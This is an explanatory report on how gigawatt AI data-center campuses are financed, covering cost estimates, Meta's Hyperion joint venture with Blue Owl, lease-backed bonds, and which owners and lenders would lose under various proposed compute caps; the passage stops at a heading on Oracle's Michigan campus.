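# How gigawatt AI campuses are financed, and who would lose money under a compute cap

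## What is being financed and what a compute cap would limit

A gigawatt campus is a group of data centers on one site that its developers expect to draw about 1,000 megawatts of electricity or more. Technology companies use these sites to train AI models and to run finished models for customers (inference). Most of the largest American sites serve either AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic or the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). One campus costs tens of billions of dollars, and much of that money now comes from people who will never use the site. A compute cap is a legal or agreed limit on the computing power that AI may use. Proposals differ widely in what they would count, and so in whose money they would put at risk.

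### What a campus consists of and what it costs

The developer buys or leases land, puts up the buildings, installs cooling equipment, and brings in power through substations that lower the grid's voltage. The last step is installing the chips, which are specialized processors held in tall cabinets called racks and wired together so that thousands can work on one job.

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs a database of the largest AI sites, puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Computing hardware takes $30 billion of that, or 68%, and the other $14 billion pays for land, construction labor, the building shell, and mechanical and electrical equipment. JPMorgan Asset Management reports a similar split of roughly 70% for chips and equipment and 30% for building. A site draws a little more power from the grid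 than its servers use, because cooling and other systems need electricity too. In a separate cost model, Epoch AI uses a ratio of 1.14 to 1 between grid power and server power. At that ratio, a campus drawing exactly one gigawatt from the grid would cost about $39 billion.

Other estimates run from $30 billion to $50 billion. The highest is from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, in a speech covered by Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Young Liu, chairman of the server maker Foxconn, put the cost at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Analysts at the broker Bernstein estimated about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The lowest is a Bloomberg scenario for a site near Abilene, Texas, reported in Exame's *Chips, refrigeração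 e energia* (2026).

| Estimate | Total per gigawatt | Chips and servers | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $44 billion | $30 billion | $14 billion |
| Foxconn's chairman | up to $47 billion | $32.4 billion | $14.6 billion |
| Bernstein | $35 billion | $20.2 billion | $14.8 billion |
| Bloomberg | $30 billion | $17.1 billion | $12.9 billion |

(Liu and Bernstein gave prices per rack, and the division in their rows is arithmetic from those prices. The categories do not match exactly from row to row.)

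The last column varies little. Nearly all the disagreement is about the price of the computing hardware, and much of that is because the estimators assumed different generations of chips. Bernstein priced Nvidia's GB200 racks, while Liu priced the later Vera Rubin racks. Bernstein said Nvidia's number was higher because Nvidia was probably looking ahead to future chips. Huang and Liu also sell the equipment whose price they are estimating. The 70% share is therefore about right for a campus full of the newest chips but somewhat too high for a cheaper one, where the share is nearer 57%. Building costs may be rising too. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield, whose figures Exame also reports, puts the average development cost without chips at $17.6 million per megawatt in the United States and Canada, up 21% since its late 2024 edition.

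Chips age much faster than buildings, which matters to anyone who lends against them. Epoch AI converts each purchase into a yearly cost using a capital recovery factor, which is the fixed annual payment per dollar spent that covers both repayment and the cost of money over the asset's life. With a yearly cost of money *r* and a life of *n* years, the factor is r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). Epoch's factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for facilities. If 70% of campus spending goes to equipment and 30% to the building, each dollar spent costs 16.8 cents a year for equipment and 3.9 cents for the building, so equipment accounts for about 81% of the yearly capital cost.

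Epoch's model puts the total yearly cost of a gigawatt of servers, including electricity and staff, at about $8.5 billion, but this depends heavily on how long the chips last. The cost rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts only three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. A lender who accepts chips as security is making an assumption about their lifespan, whether or not it appears in the loan documents.

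### Equity, debt and the companies in between

Equity is an owner's stake. Owners get whatever is left after lenders and everyone else are paid, which may be a lot or nothing. Debt is a loan with fixed terms. Collateral is property that the lender can seize and sell if the borrower stops paying.

A hypothetical company raises $10 billion for a set of buildings, $2 billion from owners and $8 billion from lenders who hold the buildings as collateral. If the tenant leaves and the buildings sell for $9 billion, the lenders recover everything and the owners get back $1 billion, half their stake. If the buildings sell for $7 billion, the owners lose their whole stake and the lenders lose $1 billion. So a cap that cut a site's value by a tenth would hurt its owners badly but might cost its lenders nothing.

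A lease lets a company use a site without buying it. The landlord borrows against the promised rent, and the lenders care more about the tenant than the buildings. As long as the lease runs and the tenant can pay, the lenders get their money even if the site is half empty. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company that sponsors create to own or finance one project. Its debts are legally separate from theirs, so if the project fails, the lenders can normally claim only what the SPV owns, plus whatever the sponsors promised in writing. Meta finances its Hyperion campus in Louisiana through an SPV.

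These arrangements also allow different parts of the same campus to have different owners. A landlord may own the $14 billion of land and buildings while the tenant, or a neocloud (a younger company that borrows to buy chips and rents them out), owns the $30 billion of hardware. A limit on chips and a limit on buildings would then affect different owners, even on the same campus.

### Why companies with cash began to borrow

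The hyperscalers used to pay for data centers mostly from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports Epoch AI's analysis of company filings, which found that capital spending at the five hyperscalers was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. At those rates, capital spending as a share of operating cash flow rises about 38% a year (1.70 divided by 1.23), so a group that spends 72% of its operating cash flow one year spends almost all of it the next. By extrapolating the two trends, Epoch estimated that capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though companies can change their plans.

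At Amazon, for example, free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) fell to $1.2 billion over the twelve months to the first quarter of 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026). Operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion over the same period, but capital spending absorbed nearly all of it. FactSet (2026) reports that the five companies responded by turning to debt, new shares and large leases. Alphabet alone raised $85 billion in equity. This was not a sign of distress, since all five were still profitable and all but Oracle held large reserves.

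Building more slowly also costs money. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled a 100-megawatt American data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life. It found that a one-year delay would destroy about $543 million of that value, compared with $441 million for a doubling of the electricity price. The model assumes that a hyperscaler pays from its own cash. Companies that borrow face an additional risk because they often have to arrange the money well before the chips arrive. If the opening is delayed, interest compounds, and lenders may renegotiate the terms or withdraw. Even a temporary limit on building could therefore end a deal that would have survived a permanent rise in power prices.

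### Four kinds of limit

A compute cap can limit the computation in a single training run or the size of one site, stop new sites, or shrink the existing stock of chips.

The most detailed proposal centers on training runs. It is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission.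 Models that exist before the treaty could receive further training only up to 10^23 FLOP. The coalition's technical body could authorize exceptions, for example for self-driving cars or medicine, and could tighten the thresholds immediately for thirty days if it saw a security risk.

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the draft's count between 50 and 100 existing models already exceed the training limit. The draft measures hardware in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that draws 700 watts. By its figures, 100,000 H100s would use up the allowance for a training run in under three hours, and the chips alone would draw only about 70 megawatts. No lawful training run would need a gigawatt campus. The campus could still run inference on permitted models, which Scher and colleagues explicitly want to preserve. For a lender, the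 threshold therefore matters less than whether customers would pay enough for inference on aging models to keep the campus full.

A facility cap, which limits the megawatts or number of chips at a single site, would work differently, and the MIRI draft's chip rules do not include one. They require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay in place under private ownership if their owners can install the monitoring equipment. Clusters under 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to a manageable number of secure sites, and the coalition could demand further consolidation. If anything, these rules would favor the owners of very large campuses, who would have secure, powered space to offer when smaller operators needed it.

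A facility cap would instead push chips out of large sites and into more numerous small ones. Its one practical attraction is that big sites are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips but would struggle to find one with fewer than 100. But without a rule that counts linked sites as one, a facility cap would mostly change how operators lay out their campuses, since they could split one in two and join the halves with fast cable. The MIRI draft closes that gap in its own rules by counting chips as one cluster if they share a building, have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same job.

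A freeze on new sites has already reached Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced, would impose a nationwide pause on new data center construction. Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, places it in a backlash over electricity bills, water, air pollution and secretive local deals, so its political base overlaps only partly with the people who worry about superintelligence. It was still a bill when Tran wrote in April 2026, and the White House was pulling the other way, with an executive order that told federal agencies to speed up permits. (Some state legislatures have moratorium bills of their own.)

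A freeze would leave finished campuses running and make them scarcer. The losses would fall on whoever had paid for land, grid connections or half-built data halls. How many of them lost money would depend on grandfathering, the exemption of projects that already exist or already have approval. A freeze that exempted every site with a permit would be much milder than one that halted construction already under way.

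The harshest limit would be a cut in the existing stock of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an arms control precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. They considered destroying chips but decided against it because inspectors can track chips and verify what they do. Their draft treaty could still shrink the stock. Operators would have to switch off any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify. The coalition's governing council could limit yearly chip production to replacing old chips and allowing modest growth, and since chips last only a few years, this would eventually cap the total. A country that left the treaty would have to give up its large clusters or disable them permanently.

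The draft treaty offers little compensation to the people who finance a campus, and its articles on chips provide for none. The commentary notes that the American government could take chips under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires payment for private property taken for public use. An appendix suggests that governments might buy chips outright, or subsidize electricity for owners who move theirs into monitored facilities. But it treats such programs as a way to find and gather clusters of about 1,000 chips or fewer, and gives them no role in collecting domestic clusters of 10,000 or more. Someone who lent against a campus that kept its chips but lost its training business would have to argue that a restriction on use amounted to a taking. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty "would impose costs on industry and financial markets".

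No international compute cap is known to be in force. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed treaty did not yet exist, and they sketched a slower route that would begin with shared information and joint declarations.

They also argue that delay makes a treaty harder, because hardware spreads and inspectors lose track of it. Delay might also matter through votes and lobbying, because an owner, landlord, lender or utility that commits money to a campus this year has an investment to protect next year. Not all of them would lose from every cap, since a freeze would spare the owner of a finished campus. The claim to be tested is that each year of building nonetheless enlarges the group whose returns depend on sites staying uncapped, and so makes a cap harder to pass.

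## Meta's Hyperion campus: who owns it, who lends and what Meta guarantees

Hyperion is a data center campus Meta is building in Richland Parish, in rural northeastern Louisiana. Meta started the project alone, then in October 2025 moved the unfinished site into a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm. Bond investors supplied most of the money. Meta will rent the finished campus from the venture and can leave after four years. If it leaves, it may owe the venture billions of dollars under a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the property is then worth less than an agreed sum.

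That guarantee persuaded lenders to accept such a short lease. Rating agencies have since disagreed about how much of the guarantee to count as Meta's debt.

### How the October 2025 deal worked

Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20% (Meta, 2025). Each side agreed to pay the same percentage of the construction cost as it owns. The total is about $27 billion for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, excluding chips, so Blue Owl's side owes about $21.6 billion and Meta about $5.4 billion.

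Meta contributed land and half-built structures. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, of which the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta and kept the other $4 billion for construction. The payment to Meta probably brought the two sides' contributions into line with their ownership stakes, the reason Meta gave for a similar payment in July 2026, when it announced a venture with the asset manager BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas. If so, Meta's net contribution at Hyperion was a quarter of Blue Owl's, or $1.75 billion, and its land and structures were valued at about $4.75 billion, nearly two-thirds of which Meta got back in cash.

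Most of the money on Blue Owl's side is borrowed. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor LLC issued $27.3 billion of notes, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. S&P grades borrowers on how likely they are to repay, and A+ is a solid investment grade. The notes are due in 2049. Meta named only the bond manager Pimco as a buyer, but BlackRock also bought some.

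Beignet probably belongs to Blue Owl's side of the deal, holds the 80% stake, and passes the borrowed money down to the joint venture. Meta's announcement counts the debt as part of the capital that Blue Owl raised, and S&P writes that Beignet borrowed to finance "its partnership with Meta Platforms", which suggests that Beignet is a partner in the venture. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) instead describes Beignet as jointly owned by Meta and Blue Owl, which would make it the venture itself.

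Meta owns no part of the company that owes the $27.3 billion. That company is an owner of the venture, so its noteholders would normally have a claim on its ownership stake, and the venture's own creditors would be paid before them.

The interest rate is less certain because Meta's announcement left it out. The figure usually given is a coupon of about 6.58%. Press reports copied at the time on invest24, a private investor's page, give a spread of 225 basis points (2.25 percentage points) over US Treasury bonds. The two figures are consistent if the matching Treasury yielded about 4.3%, roughly where long-term Treasuries traded that month. The calculations below use 6.58%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point would change the yearly debt payments by only about $20 million.

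According to the same press reports, Beignet has about $2.5 billion in equity. Together with the notes, that makes $29.8 billion, which is $8.2 billion more than Blue Owl's share of the construction cost. Interest probably explains most of the gap. Interest on the notes is about $1.8 billion a year, and no rent arrives until 2029. If investors paid for all the notes at the start, Beignet needs between $5.8 billion and $7.5 billion for interest before the first rent, depending on when in 2029 the leases begin. Fees and reserves would take up much of the rest.

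Equity therefore makes up only about 8% of Beignet's funding. If the lenders had no other protection, a 10% fall in the value of Beignet's stake would wipe out the owners' equity and leave the lenders with losses.

### The leases

Meta has signed a lease for each property on the campus, starting in 2029. Each lease has an initial four-year term, and Meta can renew it up to a total of 20 years. Meta's commitment for the initial terms is $12.31 billion, according to passages from its annual report reproduced in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026). That averages about $3.08 billion a year.

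American data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. Moody's attributes the shift to shorter terms to the equipment inside, whose main components last only four to six years. A tenant who renews has to fill the building with new chips as well as pay the rent, and no company knows yet whether it will want to do that in 2033.

If Beignet still owes the full $27.3 billion when the rent starts and repays it in 20 equal yearly payments at 6.58% interest, it pays about $2.49 billion a year, or $0.0913 per dollar borrowed. Average rent is 1.23 times that yearly payment, which looks comfortable.

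The rent goes to the venture, and Meta owns a fifth of it. If the venture distributes cash in proportion to ownership, Beignet receives only 80% of the rent, about $2.46 billion, which is slightly less than it has to pay. Rent increases, slower repayment or a rule that pays Beignet first would close the gap. S&P is unlikely to have rated the notes A+ unless the contracts included a provision like these, but Beignet's margin is still likely to be thinner than the full rent suggests.

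Under either assumption, the first four years of rent hardly reduce the debt. On the repayment schedule above, Beignet would still owe $24.2 billion at the end of 2032 if all the leases began at the start of 2029. The noteholders are relying on Meta to keep renewing the leases or pay the guarantee.

### The guarantee

Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits the guarantee with fueling a bidding war among lenders for the deal. Its basic formula is short:

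payment = max(0, *T* − *V*)

*T* is the agreed threshold and *V* is the fair value of the property when Meta leaves. The threshold starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time. Meta pays only if it terminates or declines to renew a lease during the first 16 years of operations, and only if other conditions are met, which Meta does not list in its summary.

The guarantee's 16-year limit matches the lease's renewal dates. At El Paso, Meta has a four-year lease and four options that can extend it to 20 years. If Hyperion's renewals also run for four years each, Meta can leave after 4, 8, 12 or 16 years, and the guarantee covers all of those dates. If Meta renews at year 16, it will pay rent until 2049, when the notes fall due.

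Suppose that Meta leaves the whole campus after four years, at the start of 2033, and that the threshold has fallen to $25 billion by then. (Meta has not published the schedule, so the $25 billion is an assumption, chosen to sit a little above the debt still owed.) What Meta pays depends on what the campus is worth to someone else:

| Fair value in 2033 | Guarantee payment | Four years' rent plus payment |
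|---|---|---|
| $27 billion | nothing | $12.3 billion |
| $15 billion | $10 billion | $22.3 billion |
| $5 billion | $20 billion | $32.3 billion |

In the middle case, the venture holds a campus worth $15 billion and $10 billion in cash. That would cover the $24.2 billion of notes if the campus sells for $15 billion and the noteholders have first claim on the proceeds. If Meta, as an owner, took a fifth of the cash, the noteholders might not be repaid in full.

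The bottom row shows why Meta might stay in a campus it did not much need. Leaving would cost it $20 billion immediately, while renewing for four more years would cost $12.3 billion, and the threshold would keep falling during that time. The guarantee gives Meta the strongest reason to renew when the site has lost most of its value. This helps lenders, but it also makes the right to leave worth less to Meta than a four-year lease suggests.

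The threshold applies to each property separately, so a surplus on one does not offset a shortfall on another. For example, if two properties each had a threshold of $12.5 billion and were worth $20 billion and $5 billion, their total value would equal the combined threshold, but Meta would still owe $7.5 billion on the cheaper one if it left both.

Fair value is also hard to establish. Few companies could use a two-gigawatt campus in rural Louisiana, so there are no recent sales of similar sites to compare. An appraiser will have to estimate the value, and each billion dollars taken off the estimate adds a billion to Meta's payment. The campus is also likely to lose value when demand for computing falls. If Meta left because a rival had beaten it, others would still want the site and the payment could be nothing. If Meta left because the whole industry needed less computing, or because a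 compute cap had cut what every large site could earn, the payment would be large.

The guarantee depends on Meta's ability to pay, and other claims on Meta's cash are growing. A New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion civil penalty on the company in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). The judgment accrues 15% interest, about $3.75 billion a year while it stands, which is more than the average yearly rent on Hyperion. Meta intends to appeal. It held $82.45 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, so it could pay both the penalty and a large guarantee claim, but it would have to borrow more for its building program.

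### Why Meta reports no debt for Hyperion

Meta's balance sheet shows no liability for the Beignet notes, the renewals or the guarantee. A different accounting rule accounts for each omission.

A company that controls another must consolidate it, which means putting the other's assets and debts on its own balance sheet. For a venture like this one, control under American accounting rules depends on who directs the activities that matter most to the venture's results and who stands to gain or lose significantly from them, rather than on ownership percentages. Meta concluded that it did not have to consolidate the venture, even though it manages the construction and the property, will be the only tenant, and has guaranteed part of the property's value.

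Meta's auditor, EY, accepted that conclusion but called the judgment "especially challenging" and listed it as a critical audit matter, IFR reports. American auditors must use that label for the hardest judgments in an audit. Investors can infer from it that a reasonable accountant might have found the question close, but it does not mean that EY found an error or refused to approve the accounts.

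The lease commitment stays off Meta's balance sheet until the company takes over the buildings in 2029. Meta will then record only the first four years, unless it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70%. Moody's accepts that companies can justifiably estimate a lower likelihood, because the decision is years away and would involve a lot of new hardware.

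The guarantee is off Meta's balance sheet for a different reason. American accounting rules generally require a company that guarantees someone else's debt to record the guarantee's fair value from the start, but they exempt residual value guarantees in leases. Meta has to record a liability only when a payout becomes probable, and it would pay only if the lease ended and the property was worth less than the threshold. At the end of 2025, Meta judged that payments were not probable and recorded no liability.

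Both tests can fail at once, so that Meta reports neither the later rent nor the guarantee. Suppose for simplicity that "probable" also means above 70%. If Meta has a 50% chance of renewing in 2033, renewal is not reasonably certain, so Meta does not report the later rent. Leaving is not probable either, so it does not report the guarantee. In the middle case above, renewing costs $12.3 billion over the next four years and leaving costs $10 billion. The reported liability for 2033 is zero, although Meta must do one or the other and would pay at least $10 billion either way. The result is the same for any chance of renewal between 30% and 70%.

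Moody's objects to the accounting but does not accuse Meta of breaking the rules. David Gonzales, one of the two Moody's analysts who made the case, told IFR that the accounting "is not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". Moody's wants investors to look at the cash that is likely to leave the company, and it reserves the right to add its own estimate to Meta's debt when it rates the company. It also wants Meta to disclose changes in the expected guarantee payment each year, because a rising figure would be an early sign of trouble.

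S&P took a different view when it assessed the deal in October 2025. It conceded that a site this important to Meta's business would normally be a reason to consolidate. But it thought that the leases left Meta enough freedom to walk away, and it gave the guarantee a value of zero because a third-party appraisal put the campus well above the threshold. If that holds, Meta could leave and owe nothing. S&P added that it would keep watching and might change its mind, whatever the accounting treatment. (Beignet had hired S&P to assess the structure. Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, so this is no special mark against S&P.)

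Much of the disagreement is about what the campus would be worth to someone other than Meta several years from now. S&P relied on an appraisal made before the campus began operating, when demand for large powered sites was very strong. That appraisal is weak evidence of what the market would be like if Meta decided to leave. A site with two gigawatts of power might still be scarce in 2033, in which case S&P's figure of zero would look right.

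The appraisal covers what Meta would pay if it left, but not the rent it would pay if it stayed, so it answers only part of the objection. At a flat $3.08 billion a year, renewing through year 20 would cost about $49 billion on top of the $12.31 billion for the first four years. Moody's has the stronger case on the total, because a company that plans to spend tens of billions of dollars on chips for a campus probably expects to stay longer than four years.

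Meta's total debt was $83.67 billion at the end of September 2026. Adding all the Beignet notes would raise that by about a third, to $111 billion. This is a crude upper estimate of the effect on Meta's accounts, since Meta has promised four years of rent and a capped guarantee but has not promised to repay the notes.

In *The growing financial risks from this AI boom*, Shin compares arrangements like Hyperion's with the debts that banks kept off their balance sheets before the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases, the sponsor may have to pay in bad times for assets it had moved off its balance sheet. But the banks' vehicles relied on short-term loans that investors could refuse to renew within weeks, while Beignet's notes run for about 24 years. Meta has also described its guarantee in public filings. Hyperion's investors could lose money slowly, but they cannot cause a run by asking for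 it back.

### What the structure costs Meta

Meta could have borrowed the money in its own name. It sold $30 billion of ordinary bonds at the end of October 2025, and the 20-year bonds in that sale had a coupon of about 5.5%, roughly one percentage point less than Beignet pays. On the repayment schedule used above, $27.3 billion costs about $2.49 billion a year at 6.58% and $2.28 billion at 5.5%, a difference of about $210 million a year, or $4.2 billion over 20 years. Blue Owl's funds also expect a profit on their equity. Meta pays for all this through the rent, but recovers some of the money because it earns a fifth of the rent as an owner.

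For that money, Meta gets a lower reported debt and the right to leave. If S&P is right about the value of the campus, that right is worth having, because Meta could give up an outdated site in 2033 and owe nothing beyond the rent already paid. If Meta was always going to stay for 20 years, it will never use that right, and the deal amounts to a more expensive loan that lowers its reported debt. Renting also has a drawback that the interest rate doesn't reflect. Moody's points out that a company cannot sell a leased data center or use it as collateral for more borrowing.

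The extra interest looks smaller after a year of rising borrowing costs. *"Мета" увеличава дълга си с нова емисия облигации за 15 млрд. долара* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that Meta sold $15 billion of its own bonds in November 2026. The bonds due in 2033 pay 6.25%, so Meta was by then paying almost as much to borrow for seven years as Beignet had paid to borrow for 24. Beignet's noteholders receive a fixed 6.58% from a riskier borrower, and their notes are probably worth less than they paid.

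In the same month, Moody's rated the new bonds Aa3, the same grade as before, and said it expected Meta to keep a conservative financial policy. S&P cut its outlook on Meta from stable to negative that month because of Meta's total spending, citing uncertainty about capital spending and free cash flow. Neither decision is what the February argument would have led one to expect. As far as 24 Chasa reports, neither agency mentioned Hyperion.

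### From two gigawatts to five

The October 2025 deal covers a 2.064-gigawatt campus. By July 2026 Meta had raised its plan to 5 gigawatts and $50 billion (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*). Its first public budget, less than two years earlier, was $10 billion (Stan, 2026, *Meta's Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town*).

The $50 billion almost certainly excludes most of the chips, and it may not cover all five gigawatts. The first phase costs about $13 billion per gigawatt without chips, close to the $14 billion that Epoch AI gives as typical. At the first-phase rate, buildings and power equipment for five gigawatts would cost about $65 billion. The chips would add about $150 billion at Epoch's price of $30 billion per gigawatt. The venture's lenders are financing the smaller, longer-lived part of the campus, and Meta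 has to obtain the hardware separately.

The joint venture accounts for $27 billion of the $50 billion. Meta has not said which outside investors, if any, will pay for the remaining $23 billion or more. It could cover that sum alone, since $23 billion is about two months of the $135 billion to $145 billion it expects to spend on capital projects in 2026. But its operating cash flow no longer covers its capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported $34.91 billion of capital spending against $32.79 billion of operating cash flow, which left free cash flow at minus $2.12 billion. The company has been selling bonds to fill the gap and keeping some sites off its balance sheet.

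Meta's latest quarterly filing, for the period to September 30, 2026, gives an idea of how much else it has promised. Rijo reports $454.52 billion of non-cancelable commitments, most of them tied to AI infrastructure. The equivalent line six months earlier was $237.67 billion, in Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). Leases that have not yet begun come on top of the earlier figure. They grew from $182.88 billion at the end of March to $278.99 billion at the end of June, and Meta signed about $68 billion more in July, according to BTW Media. Hyperion's $12.31 billion is less than a twentieth of the June total. (All five hyperscalers together had $662 billion of such leases at the end of 2025.)

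Hyperion looks small in these totals partly because the rules count only four years of its rent, though its leases may last 20. The data center leases that Meta signed in July run for 18 to 20 years, and the totals include all of their rent. If Meta counted all 20 years of Hyperion's leases as committed in its disclosure, Hyperion would add about $61.6 billion at flat rent, five times what it adds now.

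Those July leases also suggest that Meta is not committed to the four-year structure. Meta used it again at El Paso, where BlackRock took the 80% stake and a $12.5 billion debt sale paid for part of BlackRock's investment. For other sites, Meta accepted the long commitments that landlords traditionally want. Moody's warning may have made the short lease less attractive, or landlords may have refused to agree to it without a guarantee, but the public figures don't show which.

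The larger Hyperion needs more electricity as well as more money. Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest utility, won approval for three gas plants for the first phase and has asked for seven more, according to *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (The Lens, 2026), an article by opponents of the plan. Regulators were due to vote in December 2026 (Alford and Jacobs, 2026, *'LaPolitics': Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?*).

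The expansion could also affect the first phase's lenders. If Meta owns the newer buildings itself, it will have spare space next door whenever it needs less computing than it planned, which would give it a reason to move its work there and let the venture's leases lapse. The guarantee makes leaving expensive at first, but the threshold falls every year, and after 16 years the guarantee no longer applies to a new decision to leave.

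## Long leases and guarantees at other large campuses

Hyperion's lenders accepted four-year leases because Meta also guaranteed most of the campus's value. Lenders at several other large campuses have relied on a simpler arrangement, in which the tenant promises 10 to 20 years of rent at the start. If the tenant is too young for lenders to trust, a richer company may agree to pay if the tenant does not, which bankers call a backstop. Google has provided backstops at at least six sites.

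### Why lenders look to the lease

A developer usually builds with a loan from a bank or private lender, then repays it by selling bonds once the campus is running. Some of the developers below sold bonds before construction finished. The finished campus would have few possible buyers, as at Hyperion, so lenders rely on the rent for repayment.

Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) treats the rating of a bond backed by a data center lease as, in substance, a rating of the lease. The law firm advised on the Hyperion and Michigan financings and earns fees from this kind of work, so it has reason to stress how much the drafting matters. But it concedes that no clause can raise a bond's rating above the limit set by the tenant's credit and any guarantee of the rent.

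The amount that a lease can support follows from a short formula:

debt = *N* / (*c* × *k*)

*N* is the yearly rent after the owner's costs, *c* is the coverage ratio (how many times the rent must cover the yearly debt payment), and *k* is the capital recovery factor (the yearly payment per dollar borrowed). Suppose a campus earns $100 million a year after costs, lenders want coverage of 1.14 and the interest rate is 6.2%. A 15-year lease then supports about $841 million of debt, while a 10-year lease supports $640 million, about a quarter less. If the owner's costs are unpredictable and lenders ask for coverage of 1.3, the 15-year lease supports only $737 million. Most of the terms Clifford Chance recommends make the rent that lenders can count on last longer or vary less.

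The first of these terms, length, matters because rating agencies give little or no value to renewals that the tenant may decline. The rent from the initial term therefore has to repay the debt or reduce it to a sum that the owner can refinance. At River Bend, a Louisiana campus owned by the developer Hut 8, the tenant is Fluidstack, which runs AI computing sites for other firms. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025) gives an initial term of 15 years and three five-year options that could raise the total rent to about $17.7 billion. Lenders sized their bond only to the $7 billion of rent from the initial term.

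Tenants also must not be able to leave at will, which lawyers call termination for convenience. Clifford Chance would allow a tenant to end a lease, if at all, only after serious landlord failures or prolonged force majeure (events outside either side's control). Even then, the tenant could give up only the affected phase of the campus and would pay a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt.

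Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance as well as rent, so a rise in any of those costs does not reduce the money available to repay lenders. A fixed yearly rent increase also helps, but one tied to market rents, or to inflation without a floor, makes future income harder to predict, and rating agencies mark the bond down for it.

Many data center landlords promise a level of service and refund part of the rent after an outage. Clifford Chance prefers to move those promises into a separate operating agreement, so that a cooling failure cannot reduce the rent that repays the bond. If the refunds stay in the lease, the firm wants them capped monthly and overall, so that a tenant cannot add up refunds from several faults at once.

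Power is the largest risk. A grid operator may order a campus to use less electricity, or a utility may take back capacity that the campus has not used. Clifford Chance proposes reducing the rent in proportion, up to a limit, while giving the tenant no right to end the lease. Under a stricter version, the tenant pays full rent and gets a refund only from what is left after the lenders are paid. For example, a campus might earn $100 million a year in rent and owe its lenders $85 million when power cuts entitle the tenant to a $20 million credit. If the tenant simply paid less, the campus would receive $80 million and be $5 million short of what it owes the lenders. Under the stricter version, the tenant pays $100 million, the lenders take their $85 million, and the tenant gets the remaining $15 million back, which leaves the owner with nothing that year.

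The lease also has to stay in force if the owner defaults and lenders foreclose. The lenders need the tenant to keep paying whoever takes over the buildings, and the tenant needs a promise that the new owner will not evict it. Landlord, tenant and lender normally settle this in a separate agreement, and Moody's lowers its rating by a set amount if there isn't one.

### Three groups of bonds

Clifford Chance sorts the data center bonds of 2025 and 2026 by how closely their ratings follow the tenant's. The lowest investment-grade rating is BBB− from S&P and Fitch and Baa3 from Moody's. Bonds rated lower are high-yield, or junk.

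With some bonds, an investment-grade hyperscaler rents the whole campus and guarantees the rent, so investors are in effect lending to the hyperscaler. The Oracle-leased campus in Michigan is an example. Clifford Chance also puts Hyperion in this category, though Meta's leases last until the bond matures only if Meta keeps renewing them.

Other bonds have equally well-backed rent but a lower rating because of the project's structure. The buildings may be unfinished, or the owner may face a large final payment that it can meet only by borrowing again. At River Bend, for example, Google backs Fluidstack's rent, but the bonds are rated at the bottom of investment grade.

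High-yield bonds make up the rest. In these deals, the tenant has no credit rating, and the hyperscaler's support is missing, capped, or starts only when the rent begins. Bondholders carry the risk that the developer finishes late or that nobody else wants the building. Clifford Chance names no deal in this group, but the developer TeraWulf's bond for its Lake Mariner site in New York State fits, because Google's support is capped and starts only with the lease.

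### Oracle's campus in Michigan

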